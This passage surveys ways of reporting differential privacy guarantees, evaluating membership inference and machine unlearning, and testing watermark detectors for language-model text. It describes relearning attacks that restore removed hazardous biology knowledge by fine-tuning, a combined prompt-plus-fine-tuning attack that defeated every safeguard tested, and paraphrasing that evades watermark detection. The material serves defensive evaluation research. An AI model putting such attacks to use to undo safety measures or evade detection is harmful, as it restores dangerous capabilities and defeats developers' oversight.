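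The newer summary also has weaknesses. Kaissis and colleagues object that nobody has agreed on what counts as a low false positive rate, so researchers can pick the rate that makes their attack look best. The number is coarse when the test is small. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), which grew out of a contest to attack models trained on genetic data, reports TPRs at FPRs of 1% and 3% from 13 members and 103 non-members. An FPR of 1% allows the attacker one false alarm, and the winning TPR of 30.77% at that rate is four of the 13 members.

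An average over records is also a poor measure of the risk to the worst-off person. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment in which, at a 0.1% false positive rate, the true positive rate averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for individual records.

The same reasoning applies to guarantees that limit what an attacker can do. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, criticize an earlier privacy definition that limited only the attacker's accuracy. A limit of 51% would still let an attacker identify 2% of the members with certainty, so they limit the whole tradeoff curve instead.

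### The case for reporting μ

Kulynych and Honkela (2026) observe in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* that authors still almost always report differential privacy guarantees as ε at a fixed small δ. The first problem is that the same noise has a different ε for every δ. Authors often set δ according to the size of the dataset, so their values of δ differ, and comparing ε alone can then rank two guarantees in the wrong order. Gomez and colleagues show that noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private at every false positive rate than noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The corresponding values of μ are 1.26 and 1.31, so at a 10% false positive rate an attacker can reach a true positive rate of 49% against the first and 51% against the second.

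The second problem is that a single pair allows for attacks that the true curve rules out. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, Kulynych considers noise with ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, a fairly strict guarantee for machine learning. The pair allows an attacker a TPR of 88% at a 12% FPR, but the true curve, with μ = 0.5, allows only 25% at that FPR. For looser guarantees, the pair becomes almost meaningless. The image classifier whose curve Gomez and colleagues computed was originally reported with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They calculate that this pair alone would allow a TPR of 99.95% at a 10% FPR, while the true curve allows 61%.

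They set three requirements for a better standard. A report should consist of one or two numbers, one of which serves as a budget that successive releases use up. A smaller budget should always mean more privacy. And the numbers should accurately describe the algorithms people use. A full curve meets only the last requirement, because it isn't concise and two curves can cross. The (ε, δ) pair meets only the first. Pure ε meets the first two but fails the third, because Gaussian noise has no finite pure ε. Only μ meets all three, and it meets the last only where the real curve is close to the Gaussian curve G_μ.

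To find μ for a real algorithm, Gomez and colleagues start from the curve that an accountant program computes. It consists of short straight segments that meet at corners (αᵢ, βᵢ), where αᵢ is an FPR and βᵢ the lowest FNR at that rate. Exactly one Gaussian curve passes through each corner, and its parameter is

μᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − αᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(βᵢ).

The reported μ is the largest of these values. For the classifier, the point with a 10% FPR and a 39% FNR gives 1.28 + 0.28 = 1.56, and the largest value anywhere on the curve is 1.57. Choosing the largest keeps the Gaussian curve on or below the real one at every corner, and also below it between corners, where the real curve is straight and the Gaussian curve bows downward. The reported μ is therefore a valid guarantee, unlike the older approximation for many steps, which can overstate the protection.

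A valid μ may still be far too pessimistic, so the method includes a check. Kaissis and colleagues had introduced a distance between tradeoff curves, and Gomez and colleagues use it as the "regret" of reporting G_μ in place of the real curve f:

Δ = inf { κ ≥ 0 : f(α + κ) − κ ≤ G_μ(α) for all α }.

This is how far you have to shift the real curve, by the same amount left and down, until no part of it lies above the reported curve.

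The regret also measures how far a report can misstate an attacker's probability of guessing wrong. Suppose an attacker starts with some belief about whether the person is in the data and uses the threshold that minimizes wrong guesses. The regret is the largest difference, over all starting beliefs, between the attacker's error probability under the real curve and under the reported one. For the classifier, reporting μ = 1.57 gives a regret of about 0.001, and reporting the single pair gives 0.217. The second figure can be reproduced with an attacker who starts at even odds. That attacker must err in Φ(−1.57/2), or about 22%, of cases, but the pair alone would allow almost no errors.

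Gomez and colleagues propose treating μ as a complete description when the regret is below 0.01. At that level, reporting only μ understates the attacker's probability of error by at most one percentage point and overstates the largest possible gap between TPR and FPR by at most two. They calculate that DP-SGD meets this threshold whenever the noise level σ is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps.

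The US Census Bureau's algorithm for the 2020 census also passes, with μ = 2.702. Their program found this in seconds, while an earlier calculation of the curve took more than nine hours on 96 processors. Protection can still be weak when the number is accurate. At 2.702, the best possible attacker reaches a TPR of 65% at a 1% FPR.

A reader can use μ to calculate the TPR at any false positive rate, the ε at any δ, or the highest possible attack AUC, Φ(μ/√2). *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) uses this formula as a ceiling on attack AUC when auditing a model. The ceiling for the image classifier is 0.87.

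### Where μ fits badly

Randomized response, the survey technique in which people sometimes lie, has a curve with one sharp corner. At ε = 1, the Gaussian curve has to pass through that corner, which requires μ = 1.23 and makes it much too pessimistic elsewhere. At a 1% FPR, the real limit on the TPR is 2.7%, but the Gaussian curve gives 13.7%. At a 0.1% FPR, the two figures are 0.27% and 3.2%. The regret is 0.058, almost six times the cut-off.

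Some algorithms have no μ. Against the leaky version of randomized response, an attacker can catch some people with no false alarms, which Gomez and colleagues call a catastrophic failure. Every Gaussian curve starts at an FNR of 100% when the FPR is 0, so no finite μ covers such an algorithm. Somebody who knows only one (ε, δ) pair about an algorithm cannot rule out this kind of failure, so they cannot state a μ. For these cases and others with a high regret, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of points on the curve, alongside the usual ε.

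A bad fit can reverse a ranking. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) shows this for Laplace noise and bell-curve noise of equal variance. Laplace noise with ε = 1 has the same variance as bell-curve noise with μ = 0.71. At a 1% FPR, the Laplace noise is more private, because its highest possible TPR is 2.7%, compared with 5.3% for the bell-curve noise. But the smallest μ that covers the whole Laplace curve is 1.03, so ranking the two by μ would make the Laplace noise look less private. The regret check would have revealed the problem, since Gomez and colleagues find a regret of 0.037 for μ on the same Laplace noise. Pure ε does little better, with a regret of 0.034.

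Terada and colleagues prefer to report ε at stated false positive rates (FPRs). For each chosen FPR, they find the highest true positive rate (TPR) that the original guarantee permits, then report the pure ε that permits the same TPR. The Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, for the data used to redraw electoral districts. That pair of values barely limits an attacker, but the underlying guarantee is equivalent to an ε of 4.25 at a 1% FPR, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. At a 1% FPR, an attacker's TPR can therefore be at most 70%. A list of these values for every FPR would reproduce the original curve exactly, whatever its shape. A short list is less convenient than a single number, but it shows where on the curve each value applies.

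The position paper *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) defends the old (ε, δ) format, arguing that it can serve as a common standard because Gaussian and other guarantees all convert to it. That conversion always works, but converting back requires knowing what kind of curve the pair came from. A reader who knows that an algorithm adds plain Gaussian noise, and that ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, can recover μ = 1.31 and the entire curve. Without knowing the type of noise, the reader would have to allow for a TPR of up to 99.8% at a 10% FPR, where the real curve permits only 51%.

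For the same reason, no fixed formula converts ε to μ. Kulynych and Honkela match them by the highest ratio of TPR to FPR that each allows. Pure ε = 1 then corresponds to μ = 0.40 at a 1% FPR but to μ = 0.23 at a 0.001% FPR. They suggest μ = ε/5 as a cautious general rule, and μ = ε/3 where very improbable events don't matter.

### Do detector curves pass the same test?

One number is enough when the curve belongs to a known one-parameter family and someone has checked that the family fits the case at hand. Any quantity that always rises or always falls as the parameter increases will then do. If every detector had scores like A's, with bell curves of equal width, the AUC, the TPR at a 0.1% FPR and μ would all carry the same information. One number is also enough to rank two detectors if one ROC curve lies above the other everywhere, because all the usual summaries then put them in the same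 order. Someone still has to look at both curves to know that they don't cross.

The formula for fitting μ also works as a check on a detector. For each measured point, one calculates

Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

and sees whether the answer stays the same along the curve. For A, it is 2 at every false positive rate. For B, it falls from 3.1 at a 0.1% FPR to 2.6 at 1%, 1.9 at 10% and 1.0 at 50%. B's AUC alone would suggest a value of 1.34, and hence a TPR of 4% at a 0.1% FPR, where B actually catches 49%.

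Membership inference attacks are also detectors, and their measured curves fail this check. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Jebreel and colleagues, the full version of LiRA had an AUC of 76%, which corresponds to a value of 1.0 and would imply a TPR of 1.9% at a 0.1% FPR. They measured 10.3%, so converting from the AUC would understate the attack's TPR more than fivefold. The single-threshold attack had an AUC of 60%, which would imply a TPR of 0.3% at the same FPR. They measured 0.1%, so the conversion would overstate that attack's TPR threefold.

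Mixing records of different kinds can produce such a curve, even if each kind alone has a Gaussian one. Leemann and colleagues work out the best strategy for an attacker who faces records, some easier to detect than others. The attacker sets a separate false positive rate for each record while keeping the average at the desired value. Suppose an attack can separate 10% of the records well, with μ = 4, and cannot separate the rest at all. At an overall FPR of 0.1%, the attacker uses all the false alarms on the vulnerable tenth and finds 9.5% of all members. Allowing ten times as many false alarms raises this only to 10.5%, because almost every vulnerable member has already been found. The check gives 1.8 at the first point, 1.1 at the second and 0.2 at an FPR of 50%.

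A filter for harmful requests probably faces a similar mixture, since crude attacks score high and carefully disguised ones may look like ordinary questions. Nobody designs the spread of those scores, whereas in differential privacy the designer chooses the noise, and training adds up thousands of small random terms, which produces the Gaussian shape. The privacy accountant also computes the whole curve, so the check covers every false positive rate. Someone evaluating a filter can estimate only as many points on the curve as the test data support, and has the least data at the lowest false positive rates.

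Letting the two bell curves have different widths adds a second parameter, which helps in some cases. B then fits the family, and its AUC and its TPR at a 0.1% FPR together determine its entire curve. LiRA still doesn't fit. Jebreel and colleagues measured TPRs of 4.0% at a 0.001% FPR and 10.3% at 0.1%, and two bell curves that matched both points would have an AUC well below the measured 76%.

The 0.01 cut-off for regret isn't safe for detectors, because regret measures absolute differences, and the differences that matter at low false positive rates are small. The imaginary attack that is always right about 0.1% of users differs from blind guessing by only 0.0005 on this scale. This is less of a problem for a privacy guarantee, because the reported Gaussian curve must lie on or below the real one, and no finite μ would cover such an attack. Gomez and colleagues also plotted their fits on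 a logarithmic scale to inspect the low rates separately. A curve fitted to a detector's test results doesn't have to lie on or below the real one, so it could easily miss a small group of attacks that always get through or always get caught.

Even if a detector passed, the result would apply only to the attacks in the test set. Rewording the attacks, as in the earlier example, can leave A's curve Gaussian but halve its fitted μ from 2 to 1. A μ from a privacy proof, however, covers every attacker.

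## How can an attacker's error rates show whether a model has unlearned its data?

People whose photos or messages helped to train a model may want them removed, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give them a right to have personal data erased. Deleting the files does not change a model that has already learned from them. The developer can be sure of removing the data's influence by training a new model from scratch without it, which is called exact unlearning, but this is often too expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost over $100 million. A cheaper exact method trains many small models on separate parts of the data and retrains only those that saw the deleted records. But small models need a lot of data to be accurate, and a large deletion request may require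 retraining all of them.

Approximate unlearning changes the existing model instead of retraining from scratch. A developer may train the model further on the data to be kept (the retain set), or train it to do badly on the data to be removed (the forget set). Nobody can tell from the weights alone whether this has worked, so researchers test whether an attacker can distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones.

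### From error rates to a lower bound on ε

Training involves chance, such as the order of the training examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The attacker therefore tries to tell apart two distributions, the models that unlearning might produce and the models that retraining might produce. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of unlearning on differential privacy. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if the distributions of unlearned and retrained models satisfy, in both directions, the (ε, δ) inequality that differential privacy requires for outputs from two neighboring datasets. Exact unlearning has ε = δ = 0. The definition covers only one dataset and one forget set, so its guarantee is weaker than that of differential privacy, which covers all neighboring datasets.

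Here a false positive is a retrained model that the attacker calls unlearned, and a false negative is an unlearned model that the attacker takes for a retrained one. The definition limits these two error rates just as it limits a privacy attacker's:

FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ,

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ.

In differential privacy, ε is known from a proof and the inequalities limit the attacker. For most approximate unlearning methods nobody knows ε, but researchers can measure an attacker's error rates and solve for it:

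ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR),

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR).

Both must hold, so the larger value is the one that counts.

When δ is near 0, an attack with a 1% FPR and a 60% FNR gives ln(0.40/0.01) = ln 40 on the first line, so ε is at least 3.7. (The other line gives only 0.5.) For a second attack with a 20% FPR and a 20% FNR, both lines give ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4, so ε is at least 1.4. The second attack is more accurate. On equal numbers of unlearned and retrained models, it is right 80% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the first. But the first attack is stronger evidence against the unlearning procedure, because it is 40 times as likely to flag an unlearned model as a retrained one.

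The gap looks smaller in terms of μ, since the Gaussian curves through these two points have μ = 2.1 and μ = 1.7. Whichever parameter is used, a successful attack shows only that the true value is at least as high as the estimate from that attack. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model has unlearned its data, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

### A contest scored by ε

Triantafillou and colleagues used this bound to score the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The competition ran from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. Each team started with a model that predicted people's age group from photos of their faces. Teams had to make the model forget about 2% of its training photos, in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take, without seeing the photos.

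The organizers ran each submitted algorithm 512 times and compared the resulting models with 512 retrained models. For every photo in the forget set, they recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group and tried many rules for separating the two groups of 512 values. Some rules used a single threshold, while others used two and picked out the values in between, because some algorithms produced values bunched in the middle of the retrained models' range. The organizers took the largest ε from any rule as the photo's result. With 512 models on each side, the lowest nonzero FPR is 1 in 512, so the largest finite ε they could measure was about 6.2.

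A photo's points halved with each 0.5 increase in ε, so a photo with ε = 3.7 received 1/32 of the points of one with ε = 1.4. The organizers averaged the points over all photos and lowered the score of any algorithm that made the model less accurate on the retained photos or on new ones. Several of the top entries beat five established methods. The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99% of the model's weights before retraining it on the retained photos, and it also received the largest penalty for lost accuracy.

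Many earlier papers used a simpler measure, the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues found that methods with similar differences could have very different forgetting scores. But their own score also averages over photos. They considered using the largest ε of any photo instead and decided against it, partly because many algorithms were about equally bad in the worst case, so the measure could hardly separate them. An average makes sense for ranking contest entries, but a person who has asked for deletion cares whether the model has forgotten their own photo.

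The test also takes a lot of computation. The most rigorous version in the report uses 1,024 fresh original models and 1,024 fresh retrained ones for each of 20 repetitions, or about 41,000 training runs. Versions that reuse models need less computation and gave nearly the same ranking, although the least intensive one, which the contest had used, underrated a leading entry. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that approximate unlearning is pointless if checking it takes more computation than retraining.

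### Attacking each record separately

Hayes and colleagues asked whether the attacks in earlier unlearning papers had been too weak. Most of those attacks applied one rule to all records. The researchers instead adapted LiRA, a membership inference attack that runs a separate test for each record. Their version compares models that have unlearned the record with models that never saw it.

Researchers trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and had each model unlearn 40 sets of 200 pictures, which produced 10,240 unlearned models for each algorithm. Before unlearning, the average attack and the per-record attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best algorithms, the average attack fell below 55%, close to guessing, but the per-record attack's lead over guessing was still two to three times as large as the average attack's. Both attacks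 ranked the algorithms in a similar order, so the average attack, which needs less compute, may be enough to choose between algorithms, even though it understates how much each one leaks.

With every algorithm, some of the forgotten pictures became easier to identify after unlearning, and so did many of the retained pictures. One method trains the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set at the same time. With that method, the attack did better after unlearning on nearly 70% of the retained pictures. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the extra training on the retain set makes the model overfit to it.

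Hayes and colleagues also tested PaLM 2, a Google language model, after fine-tuning it on 300 invented examples. These were random strings, private facts about made-up people, and false answers to ordinary questions. For the private facts and false answers, the per-record attack stayed above 80% accuracy however long the unlearning ran. The random strings were best hidden after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth pass they were as exposed as before unlearning began, because the model now assigned them a much lower probability than a model that had never seen them would. The best stopping point differs between records, but the algorithms stop unlearning all of them at the same time. They tried dropping each string from unlearning once its score had reached the level of an unseen string, but the scores of many dropped strings kept falling, and the attack was still right over 75% of the time.

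Accuracy gives only a weak bound on ε. An attack that is right 80% of the time might have false positive and false negative rates of 20% each, which proves only that ε is at least 1.4. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) followed up these 2024 results by reporting true positive rates at a 1% FPR. They also chose records that models tend to memorize, reasoning that most randomly chosen records are safe anyway and hide the leak. Against an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, which increases the model's error on the forget set, their attack identified at least 20% of the forgotten pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For short word sequences from Wikipedia articles, it identified up to 54%. With δ near 0, true positive rates of 20% and 54% mean that ε is at least 3.0 and 4.0, respectively.

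Naderloui and colleagues separate two questions that earlier work had mixed up. An outsider with only the unlearned model wants to know whether a record was ever in the training data, while an auditor wants to know whether the model treats the record as a retrained model would. An unlearning algorithm can do well on one question and badly on the other, and most of those they tested did not come close to matching retraining.

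Unlearning might break the original model's differential privacy guarantee, if it had one, for the records that remain. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, therefore measure ln(TPR/FPR) for individual records, which is the first bound on ε with δ = 0. For retained records, it should stay below the guaranteed ε, but they found that existing algorithms could raise these records' risk. For forgotten records, they propose a limit as low as 0.01, which allows a TPR of at most 1.01% at a 1% FPR. Confirming a difference that small would take millions of models.

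### Certifying unlearning with a proof

Only a proof can show that ε is low. Pandey and colleagues proposed a certificate in 2025 that requires the attacker's tradeoff curve to stay above a chosen curve, and the choice of curve affects how well a method appears to work. The method they analyze takes a Newton step, then adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to hide the remaining error. A Newton step uses the slope and curvature of the training loss to estimate where training would have ended without the deleted records. Earlier work used a guarantee based on ε alone and concluded that at least two steps were necessary to keep the model accurate. One step is enough when the chosen curve is Gaussian, because the ε standard fits Gaussian noise badly and requires far more of it.

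The proof covers generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, but not deep neural networks. It applies to models with about as many parameters as training records, a case in which the assumptions of most earlier proofs fail. The number of deleted records may grow with the dataset, but more slowly than the fourth root of its size (about 32 for a million records).

Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, extend the approach to requests that concern a whole domain, such as toxic language. They ask which training examples to remove so that the edited data no longer resemble the unwanted domain but still resemble the material worth keeping. This takes two curves. With p for the edited data, p₁ for the unwanted data and q₁ for the data to keep, the conditions are

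T(p, p₁) ≤ f_d (removal),

T(p, q₁) ≥ f_c (preservation),

where T is again the lowest FNR that any test can reach at each FPR. A tester should easily tell the edited data from the unwanted data, so that curve has to be low, while the curve against the retained data has to be high.

The two demands can conflict. Suppose the unwanted and retained data follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the edited data follow a bell curve of the same width. If the edited data stay within half a standard deviation of the retained data, they can be at most one and a half standard deviations from the unwanted data. At a 5% false positive rate, a tester would then tell them from the unwanted data 44% of the time and from the retained data 13% of the time. No choice of examples could improve one figure without worsening the other. Pandey and Kulkarni work out the possible combinations for several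 families of distributions, and find that two practical ways of choosing examples cannot reach all of them.

### Can the model relearn what it lost?

Developers also want to remove dangerous knowledge from language models, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. The main worry here is that a user will restore it. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model on relevant texts. An effort curve addresses this directly by plotting recovered ability against the amount of fine-tuning.

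O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) plotted such curves in *Deep Ignorance* for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They compared filtering texts on risky biology out of the training data with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of such texts. They then fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and tested them on questions about risky biology that is not dangerous in itself. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with only safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

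The height of such a curve can reflect test-taking tricks as well as knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%. So they also used a stricter version that hid the answer options, to keep a model from gaining points by learning how to take the test.

Other researchers report only the point on the curve where the model again performs as well as one that had nothing removed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Data Filtering* for small models (254 million parameters) trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. A model treated with RMU, a widely used unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representation of a topic toward a random direction, reached that point after training on 13 million tokens of biology. A model trained without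 the biology articles took 85 million, and one trained without the medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well took 92 million. Both filtered models therefore needed well over half as many biology tokens as the full Wikipedia set contained, which was about 137 million.

Their own method, which confines biology to a small set of weights and then deletes them, also took 92 million tokens, the same as the stricter filter. On the full curve, however, it was ahead for the first 150 of the 350 steps, which would matter against an attacker who gives up early.

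Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried active suppression in *DETER*, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to push the model away from predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Document filtering | RMU after filtering | Token filtering | Filtering plus suppression |
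|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning needed by 20. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on.

Figures from different experiments are hard to compare. Undoing filtering took at least 85 million tokens of fine-tuning in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, but only 0.1 million in Glarou and Jaggi's. The different targets probably explain much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured ability by how well a model predicts medical papers. Their unfiltered model had learned about medicine from general web pages, so the filtered model needed only a little fine-tuning on medical papers to match it. In Shilov and colleagues' test, undoing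 RMU took a seventh as many tokens as undoing filtering. In the table, it took slightly more tokens than undoing filtering, but Glarou and Jaggi had applied RMU to a model that was already filtered.

The measure of effort also matters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. This figure measures how much ability the model lacks, not how hard the ability is to restore. Restoring it takes much less training, and in Glarou and Jaggi's version of token filtering it took 230,000 tokens. Rathi and Radford also ran fine-tuning attacks and found filtering about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method.

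Some papers report only how much a model's accuracy rises during the attack. This can mislead if the models start at different levels, because a model that has forgotten more has more to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing versions that perform equally poorly on the topic before the attack. An effort curve also doesn't show whether the model has lost other abilities. A model that has forgotten everything would be slow to relearn biology, so a fair report should include the damage to other abilities alongside the curve. At the largest model size, Glarou and Jaggi's suppression had almost no effect on performance on general text but harmed the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

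### Where the hypothesis test stops fitting

A relearning test can still be used to attack the claim that an unlearned model is equivalent to a retrained one. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses the usual definition of unlearning, similarity to a model retrained without the data. Fine-tuning on harmless text should not bring the removed content back in a retrained model, but it often does in unlearned models. If the two models were nearly indistinguishable before the same fine-tuning, they would remain so afterward, because no processing can lower the attacker's tradeoff curve. A clear difference in how fast they relearn is therefore evidence that unlearning failed.

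For dangerous knowledge, however, being indistinguishable from a retrained model isn't the right goal. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model is much worse at medicine than a model trained without the medical documents. An attacker could tell the two apart at once, so suppression would fail the hypothesis test. Yet the suppressed model is safer, since restoring its medical knowledge takes 20 times as much fine-tuning. Such a conspicuous gap would reveal whose record had been removed if the deleted data were personal, but few people would mind an attacker finding out that a developer had suppressed virology.

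A model that passes the test isn't necessarily safe either. A model retrained without the dangerous texts passes by definition, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about risky biology when the relevant passage was in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocked this attack, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every safeguard the researchers tried.

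It is also unclear which data the retrained model should leave out. A deletion request names particular records, but knowledge of pathogens is spread across a huge number of documents, many of them harmless. A developer has to use a classifier to choose which to remove, and the classifier makes its own false positives and false negatives. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the risky documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are risky. A tradeoff curve suits that classifier well, but it is impractical for the finished language model. Developers usually train only one, and training 512 more to estimate an error rate would be too expensive.

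No theorem sets a lower bound on an effort curve the way a privacy proof limits every attacker. The curve shows only the best attack anyone has tried, up to the point where they stopped. O'Brien and colleagues took their attacks further than any earlier work they compared, and each attack ran for about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

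## How well do watermark detectors work at different false alarm rates and under attack?

A language model adds a text watermark as it writes, so that the model's owner can recognize the text later. As Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) note in *AUTOMARK*, regulators already require watermarks and major AI companies use them. The watermark depends on a secret key that human writers don't know, which lets the designer calculate the detector's false positive rate instead of estimating it from examples. Researchers have to measure the true positive rate on reworded text separately for each attack, because no such calculation covers it.

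### Counting green tokens

The best-known scheme comes from John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who published it in 2023. He, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking*, describe what happens before the model writes each token:

1. A hash function turns the previous token and the secret key into a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input.
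2. That number determines a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The program adds a bonus δ to the model's score for every green token, and the model then picks a token at random as usual.

If Q(x) is the original probability of token x, and g(x) is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, the new probability is

P(x) = Q(x) · e^(δ·g(x)) / Σ_y Q(y) · e^(δ·g(y)).

With δ = 2, the green tokens' share of the probability rises from 50% to 88%. But where a single red token had 99% of the probability, the green share rises only from 1% to about 7%, so predictable text, such as a famous quotation, carries little watermark signal.

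Anyone with the key can check a text without the model or the prompt. The detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. For T tokens, of which G are green, and a green share γ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ)).

In a 200-token text with half the vocabulary green, a human writer who doesn't know the lists would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A count of 130 gives a z-score of 4.2, and chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 100,000 texts. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani, 2026) reports that detectors often use a threshold of z = 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1 in 32,000.

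Now somebody has another model paraphrase the text. Each new word is green only by chance, and it also changes the green list for the word after it. If 112 green tokens remain, z is 1.7 and p is about 0.045. A detector set to a 5% false positive rate still flags the text, but one set to 1% would need 117 green tokens and misses it. (The bell curve is only an approximation here. The exact binomial probability is 0.052, so an exact test would narrowly miss the text even at 5%.)

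If each token independently has a fixed chance of being green, the same arithmetic gives the whole curve. The table shows the true positive rate (TPR) at four false positive rates (FPRs).

| Text | 5% FPR | 1% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 65% green (unedited) | 99.7% | 98% | 89% | 30% |
| 200 tokens, 56% green (paraphrased) | 52% | 26% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 800 tokens, 56% green (paraphrased) | 96% | 86% | 62% | 9% |
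| 50 tokens, 65% green (unedited) | 69% | 41% | 15% | 0.3% |

For a given share of green tokens, the z-score grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long has twice the z-score. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector catches a larger share of 800-token paraphrased texts than of 50-token unedited ones.

### The best possible tradeoff

Other watermarks might do better than green lists. He, Liu and colleagues looked for the limit on all of them. In their framework, the watermark and the detector share a sequence of random numbers, such as the one that determines the green lists. Human text is independent of that sequence and watermarked text isn't, so the detector tests for independence. Nobody can list everything people might write, so they cap the false positive rate at α for the worst possible human text. They also limit distortion, meaning how far the watermark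 may shift the model's distribution over texts from the original Q. With distortion of at most ε, the lowest possible false negative rate is

min over P within ε of Q of Σ_x max(0, P(x) − α),

where x now stands for a whole text and P for the watermarked model's distribution.

This is because a human might always write the text x, so the random sequences that make the detector flag x can have a total probability of at most α. When a model writes x with probability P(x), x and one of these sequences occur together at most α of the time, so the model produces x undetected at least P(x) − α of the time.

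Suppose a chatbot answers a simple question with the same sentence 60% of the time and otherwise uses one of thousands of rare wordings. At a 1% FPR, any detector must miss at least 59% of the chatbot's watermarked answers. Raising the FPR to 5% lowers this minimum miss rate to 55%. If the FPR stays at 1% but the watermark can change the probability of any set of texts by up to 10 percentage points, the minimum falls to 49%. For an ordinary essay of 200 tokens, any exact wording is so improbable that the minimum is practically zero, even at an FPR of one in a million. These minimums apply to unedited text, and paraphrasing can raise the miss rate far above them.

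The Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that the likelihood-ratio test is optimal for distinguishing two known distributions. In *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (2026), He, Liu and colleagues explain that this guarantee doesn't hold for watermark detection, because human text can follow any distribution and the detector doesn't know the distribution of watermarked text. They also prove that designing the shared random numbers to suit the model cannot lower the minimum miss rate, but does let a simple detector reach that minimum without any knowledge of the model.

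A different group, He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors*, worked out how much distortion a given detector requires. They measure it by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the watermarked model's texts are under that model than under the original. To reach a false positive rate α and a false negative rate β, it must be at least

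(1 − β) · ln((1 − β)/α) + β · ln(β/(1 − α)).

For a 1% FPR and a 10% FNR, this comes to 3.8. At the same FNR, it is 12.1 for an FPR of one in a million. Each tenfold cut in the FPR adds about 2.1. Over 200 tokens, 3.8 is about 0.02 per token, but a 20-token reply would need ten times as much per token.

Many schemes that their designers call distortion-free leave the model's output unchanged only on average over all possible keys. A company that uses one key still shifts its model toward the texts that key favors, and users may notice that repeated answers to the same question have become more alike.

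### What survives a rewrite

Gloaguen and colleagues had AI agents invent new watermarks and compared the best of them with three existing schemes. The final test used prompts that the agents had never seen. Two language models wrote 1,000 replies each in English and in Chinese, all 200 to 300 tokens long, and a third model paraphrased them. The researchers repeated this with five keys and reported the worst result. The table gives the TPR at a 1% FPR for English replies from the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. AAR is by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, SynthID is by Google, and the last two schemes in the table are by the AI agents.

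| Scheme | Unedited | Paraphrased | Half the words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAR | 93% | 57% | 7% |
| SynthID | 95% | 71% | 12% |
| TextSeal | 95% | 66% | 15% |
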